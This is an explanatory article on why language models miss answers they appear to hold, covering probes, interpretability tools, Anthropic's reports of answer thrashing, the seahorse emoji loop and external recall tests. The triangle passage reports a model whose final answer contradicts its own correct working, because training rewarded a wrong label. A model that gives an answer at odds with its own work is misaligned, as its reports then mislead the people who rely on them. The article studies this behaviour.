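# When a language model cannot state an answer it seems to know: how to test for it and how to explain it

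## What it means for a model to know an answer and not say it

A large language model is a program that writes replies after training on a very large body of text. It may answer a factual question wrongly because it never learned the fact, but sometimes it misses a direct question about a fact that it reproduces in another setting. An ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish these two errors. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) argues that they need different repairs: a larger model or more training data if the fact is missing, and later training in using stored facts if the model has the fact but fails to retrieve it when asked.

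*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with publicly available weights, was asked "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus. The expected answer was "Volvo Buses", though the grader also accepted "Volvo". But B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model assigned a probability of 0.761 to "BMW" and 0.012 to "Volvo". "Volvo Buses" did not appear in 1,000 sampled replies. The researchers then used a probe, a small classifier trained to estimate from the model's internal states whether a candidate answer was correct. Out of six candidates, the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, with a score of 0.465, and "Volvo" second, with 0.080. "BMW" came fifth, with 0.024.

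So the internal states favoured the right answer while the output favoured a wrong one. The example is slightly weaker than it looks, because the probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465, which is higher than its rivals but just below the one half needed to class it as correct. The question also contains the word "Volvo", and a probe could give an answer a higher score merely because it repeats the question. Repetition can't fully explain the preference, since "Volvo" alone repeats the same word and scored far lower, but a single question can't show how much of the preference comes from knowledge of buses.

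### Having, producing and reporting

A model produces an answer by writing it in reply to the question, which anyone can see. Researchers can't directly observe whether a model has an answer, so they infer it from some other test that the model passes. What they mean by "having an answer" depends on the test.

Calderon and colleagues test whether a model encodes a fact by looking at its behaviour. They give it a passage like the one in which it probably met the fact, cut off just before the answer. If the model completes the passage correctly, they count the fact as encoded, even if the model fails a plain question about it, and they call errors on encoded facts recall failures. In their hypothetical example, a model can name the Boardwalk club when asked where Oasis played their first gig, but can't name the band when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. They would say that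 this model encodes the fact but doesn't know it, because they reserve "knows" for facts that a model gets right across different phrasings and in both directions.

Gekhman and colleagues instead define knowledge by how a model ranks answers. Under a given scoring method, a model knows a fact to the degree that correct answers score higher than plausible wrong ones. The scores may come from the model's output probabilities or from its internal states. They call it hidden knowledge when the internal scores rank answers better than any output-based method does. The two definitions may not count the same facts as known. For example, a model might complete a familiar passage by rote even though its internal states do not separate the right answer from a wrong one.

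A report is what a model writes about whether it has an answer or is producing it, such as "I don't know" or "I know this but keep writing something else". Having an answer, producing it and reporting on it do not always occur together. A model may write the right answer by guessing or by working it out from other facts, and it may encode a fact even when it writes "I don't know". Like any other text a model generates, a report can be true or false, so checking it takes separate evidence of whether the model has the answer and whether it produces it.

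When a researcher offers a candidate answer and asks the model to judge it, the result falls somewhere between having an answer and reporting it. Asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, which it was, Gemma gave the reply "True" a probability of 0.980. It gave "True" the same probability for "BMW Group", which was wrong. An experimenter who had offered only the right answer would have overestimated the model's ability to recognize it.

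Someone who sees only the reply can sort failures by how they look. Usually the model gives a wrong answer without comment. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, refusals and other replies that the grader could not mark simply right or wrong made up less than 5 percent of the total, but the prompts asked for only the answer, which left little room for comment. Sometimes the model abstains, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know. In a few recorded cases, the model visibly struggles in the text. In what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls answer thrashing, a model tries to write one answer, writes another, notices the error, and repeats it.

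The same failure can have different causes. Gemma could answer "BMW" without comment because the bus was not in its training data, because it had learned about the bus but failed to recall it, because it recalled the bus but the association with the engine still determined its answer, or because some training text named the wrong maker. A model may also abstain because it lacks a fact, or because training made it decline questions it could answer.

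### The missing word in people

Psychologists have studied a similar failure in people for sixty years, and language model researchers borrow their comparisons and some of their test designs. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person feels sure of knowing a word but cannot produce it. In *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, Alan Brown (1991) concluded that people have this experience about once a week and find the word during it about half the time.

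*The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (Brown and McNeill, 1966) showed how to induce the tip-of-the-tongue state. The experimenters read the definitions of 49 rare English words to 56 students. Students who couldn't think of a word, but felt sure they knew it and were about to recall it, guessed its number of syllables and first letter and wrote down any words of similar sound or meaning that came to mind. The experimenters then read out the target word. The definition of "sextant" put nine students into the state. Some of the words they wrote down were close in meaning ("astrolabe", "compass") and others were close in sound ("secant", "sextet", "sexton").

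Students signalled 360 such states. In 233 of them the target word was known, because the student either recognised the word read out or found the intended word unaided. They gave the right number of syllables 57 percent of the time. The paper gives the same figure for the first letter, but its breakdown adds up to 117 correct guesses out of 233, or about half. Words that students offered as similar in sound shared the target's first letter in 49 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for words offered as similar in meaning.

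People in a tip-of-the-tongue state seem to retrieve only part of the word, but Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, note that Brown and McNeill never collected the same guesses from students who could not recall the word and were not in the state. Koriat and Lieblich added that comparison in 1974 and found more partial recall in the state. But when Huebert and colleagues, in 2023, measured accuracy only over the guesses people offered, the advantage disappeared. People in the state offered more guesses, but no larger share of them was right. Likewise, a correct fragment from a model is evidence of a stored fact only if such fragments turn up more often than they would by guessing.

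*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965), published a year before Brown and McNeill's study, tested a related judgement called the feeling of knowing, which is a person's belief that they would recognise an answer they have failed to recall. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe Hart's method as recall, judgement, recognition. People try to answer questions, judge whether they would recognise each answer they could not recall, and then take a multiple-choice test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, Hart found that the judgements were a relatively accurate guide to what people would later recognise. According to Koriat (1995), many later studies found the same correlation, although the feeling can be mistaken.

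Nelson and colleagues found that people with a stronger feeling of knowing searched their memory for longer before giving up, but only when they had produced no answer. When they had given a wrong answer, the relation was absent or reversed. Most model failures are wrong answers, so psychologists' findings about people who can't produce an answer may be a poor guide to model failures.

### Weak link or competing word

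The two main accounts of what goes wrong in the person both start from the idea that speaking a word takes two steps, selecting the word that fits the meaning and then retrieving its sounds. In the account that Deborah Burke, Donald MacKay and colleagues published in 1991, the first step succeeds, but the link from the word to its sounds is too weak to complete the second. Rare use, long disuse and ageing all weaken the link, as American Scientist's *Tip-of-the-Tongue States Yield Language Insights* (2008) explains. In the older account, a wrong word comes to mind and blocks the right one.

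The accounts predict opposite effects from hints. A similar-sounding word should help if the problem is a weak link, because it strengthens the link, but should make things worse if the problem is competition. Meyer and Bock (1992), in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, gave people cue words straight after the definitions and found that related cues helped more than unrelated ones. An earlier experiment by Jones had suggested the opposite, but that result came from a small group of unusually difficult definitions.

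Later work partly supported the blocking account. The experiments in American Scientist found that words sharing the target's whole first syllable helped people find it, while words sharing only its first sound did not. The effect of a shared syllable also depended on the part of speech. Reading "banish" helped people find "bandanna", but reading "banjo", a noun like the target, did not, and it made recall worse for people in their late seventies and eighties. We would expect this if words of the same part of speech compete for the same slot in the sentence.

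Wrong words also come back. Oliver and Humphreys (2019), in *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat*, tested 40 students twice, a week apart. When a tip-of-the-tongue state recurred for a word, the same stray information recurred in 26 percent of cases, against 13 percent when the student had not known the word either time. They suggest that the system gets stuck in a particular wrong pattern, which differs from plain weakness and is not quite a block by a rival word. A wrong word that keeps coming to mind may also be an effect of the state and not its cause, as Kornell and Metcalfe found in a 2006 study cited by Cleary and Schwartz.

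The same two explanations are possible when a model fails to give the right answer. The right answer may never gain much support anywhere in the network, or it may gain support while a wrong answer gains more. Here too, ranking the wrong answer "BMW" first doesn't by itself show that "BMW" suppressed the right answer, "Volvo Buses". "BMW" may have ranked first because no other answer had much support.

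### Where the comparison stops

Calderon and colleagues compare a model that has encoded a fact but cannot recall it to a person in the tip-of-the-tongue state. They compare the model's better performance on multiple-choice questions to the feeling of knowing. They say, with good reason, that they are not claiming the model has human-like processes.

Cleary and Schwartz define the tip-of-the-tongue state as a feeling, so a failure to recall is not enough to establish it. Tests on a model record its outputs and internal numbers, neither of which measures a feeling. A 1966 study of people had a similar limitation. Freedman and Landauer put "tip of the tongue" in the title of their paper but never asked people to report the state. They inferred it from failed recall followed by successful recognition, and Cleary and Schwartz conclude that the paper has little to offer about the experience. Experiments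 on models can likewise establish a gap between recognition and recall, which is worth establishing, but they do not show whether a feeling accompanies it.

The mechanism differs too. In both human accounts, the failure occurs between selecting a word and retrieving its sounds. A language model has no separate store of word forms, so it has no exact counterpart to that weak link. People also learn the error. *Why words get stuck on the tip of your tongue* (Jarrett, 2015) describes experiments by D'Angelo and Humphreys in which getting stuck on a word made people more likely to get stuck on it again, even after the experimenters had told them the answer. Finding the word from its first few letters prevented the relapse. A model in ordinary use does not change its weights between conversations, so when it fails twice on the same question, the cause was in place before the first failure.

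### How a transformer writes an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it instead of replacing it, what an early layer adds can remain until the end unless a later layer cancels it.

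A layer's attention part brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "B58" can reflect the "Volvo" before it. The layer's feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the last position of the prompt must contain everything the model will use to choose the first token of its reply.

The last step is the readout, which turns that final vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so a difference between logits becomes a ratio between probabilities. A token whose logit is 4 higher than another's is about 55 times as probable. As a complete reply, "BMW" was about 63 times as probable as "Volvo". The program then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according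 to the probabilities (sampling). Before computing the probabilities, the program divides the logits by a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1, which Gekhman and colleagues used, leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values make them more even.

The chosen token joins the text and the whole computation runs again for the next one. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product:

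P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

and so on, down to the marker that ends the reply. For "Volvo Buses" the product was tiny. Gekhman and colleagues list its geometric mean per token as 0.001, and for an answer of two or more tokens that implies a probability of a few millionths at most. A thousand samples had almost no chance of catching it.

The product also shows two reasons why the gold answer was improbable. At the first token, "BMW" was far more probable than "Volvo". "Volvo" followed by the end of the reply was also thousands of times more probable than "Volvo Buses", so even in the rare replies that began correctly, the model nearly always stopped there. The grader accepted "Volvo", so this second problem did not lower accuracy, but it helps explain why the full name never appeared, and checking only the first token would miss it.

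### Tools for looking inside

The logit lens applies the readout to a middle layer, as though the network ended there, to see which tokens score highest. Suppose that on the bus question "Volvo" scored highest at some middle layer and "BMW" at the last. The right token would then have had support that it later lost, which is some evidence against the explanation that the model never had the fact. It would not show that the model had selected Volvo as its answer and later replaced it, since "Volvo" might score well in the middle layers just because the question contains the word. If the lens doesn't find the right token, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the information, because the readout is fitted to the last layer and middle layers may hold the same information in a form it does not detect.

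A probe avoids that problem by learning its own way of reading the states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear classifier, mostly on questions that the model could answer, with one correct and one incorrect reply to each, and chose the best layer on separate data. When a probe succeeds on new questions, the states contain information that separates right answers from wrong ones, but the model may not use that information when it writes. Their probe also scored answers that were supplied to the model, so a high score for "Volvo Buses" shows that the answer can be recognised from the states after the model has read it, but not that it could be found there beforehand.

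Researchers test whether an internal state affects the output by changing that state. In activation patching, they copy a state from one run into another and record how the answer changes. For example, they could ask the model about "the bus called Volvo B58" and, if it answered correctly, copy its state at "B58" into the run that gave "BMW". A switch to "Volvo" would show that the copied state was enough to change the answer. It would not prove that the original error arose at that position, because several different patches may repair the same error, and a patched run mixes states that might never occur together in normal use.

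Some tools look for features, which are directions in a model's internal states that are each active for one recognisable concept, such as buses or car engines. If an engine feature is active on the bus question, the state contains something that usually goes with engines, which would fit the idea that the model interpreted B58 as the engine. People or another model label a feature by looking over texts on which it is active, and the label can be too broad or wrong. An active feature may also have no influence on the answer, so the usual check is to strengthen or suppress it and see whether the output changes.

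An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one output token on one prompt, and through which other features. For the output "BMW", it might trace a path from "B58" through an engine feature to the company's name. The graph is usually built from a simplified version of the network that leaves part of the computation unexplained, so the path is best treated as a hypothesis until someone intervenes on its features in the original model and the answer changes as the graph predicts.

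## Cases in which a model says it keeps writing the wrong answer

In answer thrashing, the conflict is visible in the reply, unlike in Gemma's "BMW" reply, which contained no hint of another answer. Such a reply seems to prove that the model has the right answer and can tell it is failing to give it, both of which are usually hard to establish. The model did have the right answer in the best-documented case, but a similar loop can occur when no right answer exists.

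The main evidence on answer thrashing comes from Anthropic's system cards, the documents on training, testing and behaviour that the company publishes with its models.

### A triangle with an area of 24

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic prints excerpts from a training transcript. The model has to find the area of a triangle, which it calls S, and its working arrives at

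−½ S = −12

Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24. The model instead writes 48, puts a tick beside it and adds that the result is interesting. It then multiplies correctly and confirms that S is 24, but still gives 48 cm² as its final answer.

After that, the text alternates between the two numbers. The model writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and soon states again that the answer is 48. It switches to capital letters, blames a demon, and at one point suggests accepting 48 and moving on. Its final solution derives S = 24 on one line and puts 48 in the answer box on the next.

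The model could write "24", and it does so repeatedly in the excerpts, sometimes right after "The answer is", which it follows with 48 elsewhere. A person in a tip-of-the-tongue state can't produce the word at all, so the resemblance is looser than the model's complaints suggest. The right answer also came from a different source than in the bus example. Gemma would have had to recall the maker of the Volvo B58 from training, whereas Opus 4.6 worked out 24 as it went along, so if either number came from memory, it was 48.

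Anthropic thinks the model learned during training to give 48 as its final answer, although the correct answer is 24. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, and a program scores each attempt, often by comparing the final answer with a stored label. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The label for this problem was wrong, so an attempt that ended in 48 scored higher than one that ended in 24, however good its algebra. The same algebra presumably still earned rewards on correctly labelled problems, so nothing pushed the model to unlearn it. The model could therefore learn both sound algebra and a fixed final answer that contradicted it, which is roughly the conflict Anthropic describes.

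Anthropic says it often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels, but gives no count. It had seen similar episodes while training the previous model, Opus 4.5. It saw none in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and did not expect many outside training.

### Evidence that the model had memorised 48

If Opus 4.6 had memorised 48, its internal states should contain some sign of the number before it starts working out the answer. Anthropic used two tools to look for that sign.

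The first was an attribution graph for the output "48". It traced the output back to a "say 48" feature, which promotes that number as output and was already active during the problem statement. This timing helps rule out the possibility that the repetition began with a single arithmetic slip. Language models tend to repeat what is already in the text, so after one slip, each 48 could make the next more likely. But copying can't explain a feature that is active before the model has written anything, unless the problem itself contains 48, and Anthropic does not reproduce the problem. Copying may still have helped keep the repetition going once it had begun.

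The second tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to take internal states as input and describe their contents in words. Anthropic gave it the state at one token of the problem statement. Its descriptions included recognition of a classic geometry problem and the words "the standard answer is 48".

An oracle writes fluent text whether or not the state supports it, so its descriptions can be guesses. This oracle is unlikely to have produced exactly 48 by chance, but if Anthropic built it from a copy of the same model, it may have identified the problem from the state and supplied the number from its own weights. Its description would then still be evidence that the model's weights had stored 48 as the answer to this problem, but weaker evidence that the state at that token contained the number.

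Both results fit what Anthropic knew about the label, which is arguably the strongest evidence of the three because it explains why the wrong number was 48. But Anthropic does not report suppressing the "say 48" feature to see whether the model then put 24 in the box. It also doesn't give the probabilities of the two numbers at the points where the model chose between them, which would show how close each choice was. Anthropic traced only one transcript, so the result can't establish how often other loops have the same cause.

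### Panic, frustration and the model's own comments

Anthropic also examined features connected with emotion. It found them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal states down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Three of the emotion features relate to thrashing.

A feature for panic and anxiety was active in cases of thrashing, but also in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. A feature for self-deprecating admissions of error, usually about misspeaking or mistyping, was active in many thrashing transcripts. A feature for frustration was active in some thrashing transcripts, and also when the model was stuck but not thrashing. In one such case, the model kept arriving at I = I while trying to evaluate an integral. The feature was active even though the model wrote that the result was amazing, after an exclamation about another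 tautology.

The error feature fits the case most closely, since the model keeps saying that it has mistyped. But it adds little to what the transcript already shows, because a feature for such admissions should be active on text that contains them, whatever produced the wrong number. None of the three features helps to decide whether the model had the right answer.

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic interviewed it in three separate conversations. In one, the model had no background material. In each of the others, it had either drafts of the system card, or the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's intended values, or both. In one of the three interviews, the model wrote that thrashing might be a bad experience, if the model has experience at all, because something external to its reasoning overrides its own computation.

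This comment, made in a different conversation, is about a kind of episode and is not evidence that the model experienced anything. Whether such reports reflect internal states at all is a separate question. The wording is also slightly misleading about the mechanism. On Anthropic's account, 48 comes from outside the written working, but from the same network weights that did the algebra.

### Memorised sequences in Claude Mythos Preview

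Two months later, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic revised its explanation because wrong labels did not account for every case. The loops also occurred on things like variable names in code, which may have no labelled answer. Anthropic now suggested that memorised sequences in general could cause the loops.

Suppose that a program uses the name "user_id", but nearly all the similar code in the training data has "userId" on the same line. The model reads the program correctly and states that it needs "user_id", but when it reaches that line it writes "userId", as in the code it was trained on. This can happen even if the training data contains no mistakes, so an investigator who finds a loop and then finds that the label was right has not ruled out memorisation.

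Changing the wording could test this explanation. If the wrong answer depends on a familiar sequence, renaming the triangle, rearranging the problem or restructuring the code should make that answer less likely without disrupting the correct reasoning. Anthropic reports no such test in either card.

The April card also describes the behaviour more narrowly. In February, Anthropic described thrashing as oscillation between two candidate answers. The April card describes a model that intends one word but outputs another, recognises the mistake, and repeatedly fails to correct it. "Intends" is an inference from the text, but the narrower description is more useful because it excludes a model that can't decide between answers.

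Thrashing is rare even in training. Anthropic estimates that it occurs in about 0.01 percent of transcripts, and that it was about 70 percent less common in training Mythos Preview than in training Opus 4.6. If the first figure refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03 percent. In most cases the model recovered and gave the right response in the text meant for the user. Occasionally it returned a null answer instead, such as an empty list. Someone who saw only that reply could not tell that the model had produced the right answer earlier.

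Anthropic estimated that the panic feature was active in about 0.5 percent of Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning episodes. That is at least ten times the share of transcripts with thrashing, so most of the feature's activity must have come from something other than thrashing.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead measured emotion with emotion vectors, which are directions in a model's internal states that represent emotion concepts. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) had described such representations in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic averaged its results over 40 examples of thrashing. The measurements for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it looped, and returned to normal when it recovered. Those for "safe", "content" and "calm" did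 the opposite.

An average over 40 examples is better evidence than one transcript, and the pattern follows the course of the loop closely. If the rise begins before the first angry word, the vectors are tracking more than angry text. But Anthropic gives no matching average for ordinary mistakes that the model notices and corrects at once, so the pattern may occur whenever the model notices an error, not only when it thrashes.

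Two other transcripts in the same card suggest that negative emotion vectors are a poor guide to whether a model has an answer. In one, Mythos Preview had to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The vector for "desperate" rose while the model wrote that it was stuck, then fell when it settled for a trivial special case, which it then reworked 56 times. In the other, a broken software tool returned no output over 847 attempts. The vector for "frustrated" peaked early, and the one for "desperate" rose gradually. These vectors rose in both cases even though the model had no right answer that it was failing to write.

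### Models that keep changing their minds

Later cards report rates of sustained uncertainty, which is easy to confuse with thrashing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, defines it as ten or more reversals in which the model commits to an answer and then changes it. The rate never exceeded 4 percent in training transcripts of Opus 5. For an earlier model, Opus 4.8, it had passed 10 percent early in the same phase of training.

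These figures are hundreds of times higher than the estimate for thrashing, but they don't mean that thrashing has become common. In the example that Anthropic prints, Opus 5 is working on a probability problem with two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. It changes its mind 30 times, with a good deal of shouting, but it never means one number and writes the other in the excerpt. It gives reasons for both answers, writing that 2/5 makes more use of the problem's setup, that 1/3 makes the problem well posed, and that it is close to fifty-fifty between them.

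The triangle transcript has no such balance. Every step of the algebra leads to 24, and the model offers no mathematical reason for 48 beyond having written it. A reader can separate the two kinds of case by listing the reasons the model gives for each answer and checking whether they all support the one it fails to keep. Both transcripts would count as thrashing under the February description, but only the triangle transcript does under the April one.

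Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. The model had the lowest rate of sustained uncertainty of those Anthropic measured. Replies with many reversals were three to five times as likely as others to express distress. Anthropic attributes only about 1 percent of the distress to broken or impossible tasks, and the rest to tasks that were hard or whose answers were hard to verify. A problem with a wrong label would presumably count as broken, so probably few of these distressed replies are repeats of the triangle case.

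### The seahorse emoji

In the triangle case, a right answer existed and the model could write it. Neither is true in a better-known case, the seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that defines emojis, has never included a seahorse. When users asked ChatGPT for one in September 2025, it often replied that the emoji existed, printed something else, said it was wrong, and tried again. In loops that users posted, the model offered a unicorn, a dragon, a shrimp and a jellyfish, and took back each one.

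Models other than ChatGPT also held the mistaken belief that a seahorse emoji exists. Blackwell's *The Seahorse Emoji Illusion* reports that the researcher Theia Vogel asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 whether there was one, and all three said yes. Many people make the same mistake, and some insist that they had the emoji on their phones in 2016. In a passage reproduced in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Vogel suggests that models may have picked up the belief from such people or generalised from the many other sea animals that do have emojis. A proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

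A false belief explains why a model answers yes, but not why it then prints a fish or a horse. Vogel used the logit lens to investigate that step. In a version of the explanation that *Is there a seahorse emoji?* credits to Brian Huang, a model that is about to write a word builds a final residual state similar to the readout's vector for that word. Here it combines "seahorse" and "emoji" into a state that would suit a seahorse emoji if one existed, but the readout has no vector for it.

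The readout scores each token with a dot product, multiplying the final state and the token's vector entry by entry and adding up the results.

logit of token *i* = *w*ᵢ · *h*

Here *h* is the final state and *w*ᵢ is the vector for token *i*. As an invented example, suppose the vectors have only three entries, for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji", and the model builds the state (1, 1, 1).

| Token | Vector | Logit |
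|---|---|---|
| the word "horse" | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| seahorse emoji, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

The real vocabulary lacks the last row, so the program has to choose among the others, and the fish and the horse tie for the highest score. Real vectors have thousands of entries and many emojis take more than one token, but the same problem occurs. The readout always gives some token the highest score, even when none fits.

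Ordinary text generation is enough to explain the loop that follows. Once the model has written an emoji, such as a fish, it processes that emoji as input and can detect that it isn't a seahorse. It writes a correction and tries again, but its internal state is much the same as before and the vocabulary still has no seahorse emoji. In the triangle case, the model likewise comments on 48 after writing it. To make such a correction, the model must compare what it has written with what the context calls for, but it doesn't need to have the right answer available.

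From the outside, the seahorse loop has most of the features that make thrashing look like blocked knowledge. The model claims to have an answer, its attempts are close in meaning, it rejects them correctly, and it keeps trying. Internal evidence could mislead as well. If a logit lens found "sea" and "horse" in the middle layers, that would show that the model was representing a seahorse, but not that a seahorse emoji exists. This kind of struggle can come from a state that the model has put together from familiar parts, much as people can feel they know something when they don't. In the triangle case, by contrast, the target answer appears in the text, with a derivation that anyone can check.

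Later tests give more evidence of how widespread the behaviour was than of its mechanism. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, an informal test set up after the first posts, gives models a "delusion score" that rises with the number of delusional replies. One release covered 360 calls to six models, including Qwen3 Max, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and reported an average score of 126.83. Another reported 154.33. The benchmark scores only the replies, so it isn't evidence for or against the explanation based on the readout.

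The failure also varies between products. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes ChatGPT looping while Gemini and Meta AI answered that no such emoji exists. Gemini and Meta AI also had information about the blog post on the phenomenon. They may have answered correctly because they had access to text about this puzzle, in training or through a search, and might still loop over another plausible but nonexistent emoji that nobody has written about. These tests don't establish how models released in 2026 behave, and asking them about the seahorse may no longer be a good way to find out.

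### What to record

Anyone who comes across a loop should first check the right answer without relying on the model, for example by redoing the algebra or looking up the emoji in Unicode's list. If the answer exists, they should then save enough material, beyond a screenshot of an excerpt, for someone else to test whether the model has the answer and where it goes wrong.

- Save the prompt word for word, with earlier messages, attached files and any system prompt (standing instructions that the user may not see). If a memorised sequence causes the error, a small change of wording may remove it, and a paraphrase of the prompt would then be useless for reproducing the case.

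- Keep all samples, including those in which nothing went wrong. The prompt should go unchanged into fresh conversations, because a model that can see its earlier loop may copy from it. Twenty clean replies are less reassuring than they sound. At 95 percent confidence they are still compatible with a loop in up to about 14 percent of replies.

- Save the complete reasoning text where the product provides it, and say so if it provides only a summary. Mythos Preview usually recovered before its final response, so the response alone would have looked normal. It helps to mark where the right answer first appears, what led to it, where the wrong answer first appears, and where the model first objects.

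- Record token probabilities at every point where the model is about to write the answer, for the right token as well as the wrong one, together with the temperature. The text alone is a rough guide to them. If the wrong token had a probability of 0.9 at each of five attempts, all five would go wrong about 59 percent of the time. At 0.5 that would happen about 3 percent of the time. Some services return only the few most probable tokens. If the right one is not among them, its probability is unknown and should not go down as zero.

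- Note the exact model version and the date, along with the reasoning settings and any tools that were switched on. "ChatGPT" is the name of a product, and the model behind it changes. Web search matters too, since a model that can search may find an article about the seahorse emoji and repeat its conclusion.

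## Testing from outside whether the model has the answer

Most people who come across a wrong answer can't inspect the model's internal states, so they can only send more prompts and read the replies. Five tests can be done this way, and it makes sense to start with the ones that change the question least: asking it again, rewording it, putting it after a passage like one in the training data, reversing it, and finally offering the answer as one of several options.

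### Asking the same question again

When a program samples replies, the model may give a wrong answer the first time and the right one later. If each reply is correct with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent replies is correct is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The average of this over a set of questions is pass@k. In practice nobody knows *p*, so researchers draw *N* replies, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate

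pass@k = 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* replies that contain no correct one. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets a gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign that a model can produce a solution but does not produce it consistently.

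Guessing can produce the same gap. If a model picks uniformly at random among 20 plausible answers, it is wrong with probability 0.95 each time, so the chance of at least one right answer in 16 replies is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 percent. One right answer in 16 replies is therefore hardly evidence that the model has the answer. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a more extreme case, in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, got every problem in a set right at least once when given 8,192 attempts at each. These were probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values.

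They propose counting a question as solved only if a minimum share of the replies is correct. Across five kinds of maths problem, the same model got at least a fifth of its replies right on 15 percent of problems, but at least four fifths right on only 1 percent. Requiring a majority is a reasonable middle course, since the model that guesses evenly among 20 answers would get 9 or more of 16 replies right only about once in 60 million tries.

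Models don't always guess evenly, though. A model might answer "Florence" whenever it is asked where an obscure Italian painter was born, and sometimes be right. Sampling more answers about the same painter can't expose this, because the same preference produces all of them. Asking about several painters who were born elsewhere helps. If "Florence" comes up just as often for them, it is a default answer and not evidence that the model knows where the first painter was born.

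If the right answer never appears, the model may still have it, as the bus example suggested.

### Rewording the question

A correct answer to a paraphrase shows that the model can produce the answer and that something about the original wording prevented it from doing so. But the paraphrase must not add information. "Who makes the Volvo B58 bus?" tells the model which B58 the question is about, so a correct answer would suggest that the model had misread the original question rather than failed to recall the maker. Trying many paraphrases and reporting the one that worked also brings back the guessing problem, since each paraphrase gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

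Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons between questions that stayed close to a source text and more conversational versions. But they compared overall success rates, which would not change if rewording helped the model recall some facts and made it miss as many others. A paraphrase is therefore still worth trying when the model fails on a single question.

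### Completing a passage

Calderon and colleagues test whether a model has encoded a fact by having it complete a passage, and they built a benchmark called WikiProfile to run this test on a large scale.

They started with the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, since developers very probably train their models on Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, used prompts that the researchers had refined by hand to mark the names, dates and other entities in each paragraph. It then selected up to three that the preceding text should narrow to one answer without making that answer easy to guess. After further checks and some balancing by topic, 5,000 candidate facts remained. Gemini wrote questions about each fact and checked them with Google Search. Facts were dropped if any of their questions had several answers. The researchers then reviewed the facts with at least one question that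 all the strongest models had got wrong, removed 43 bad facts, and ended up with 2,150.

One of these facts is about Love and Money, a Scottish band that bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the band Friends Again.

| Test | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Completion | The Wikipedia paragraph, cut off just before Paterson's name |
| Contextual question | The same paragraph, followed by a question asking for the bassist's name |
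| Direct question | A question asking which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again |
| Reverse question | A question asking which band Paterson formed with them |
| Multiple choice | A direct or reverse question with four options |

The direct and reverse questions each come in two wordings, and each wording has a multiple-choice version, which makes ten tests per fact. The models answered every test eight times at a temperature of 1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the replies. The grade *g* of a question is the number of correct replies divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out replies that were only partly right or that the grader could not judge. This grade makes their definitions of encoding and knowing exact:

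- A model **encodes** a fact if *g* > 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tests.
- A model **knows** a fact if *g* > 0.5 on all four direct and reverse questions.

The researchers switched thinking off for all the passage tests. With thinking on, a model writes intermediate text before its final answer, which could let it work out a fact it had not stored.

The passage test can overcount the facts a model has encoded in two ways. First, the passage contains clues. The one about Love and Money gives the band's city, style and other founders, so a model that had never read about Paterson might still guess a likely Glasgow bassist. Gemini screened out facts it rated as guessable, but those ratings come from only one model. A better check would use passages about events after the model's training, which it could complete correctly only by guessing or inference, but Calderon and colleagues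 don't report one. Second, a model may have memorised the paragraph as a string of words without being able to use the fact anywhere else, and the definition deliberately counts this as encoding.

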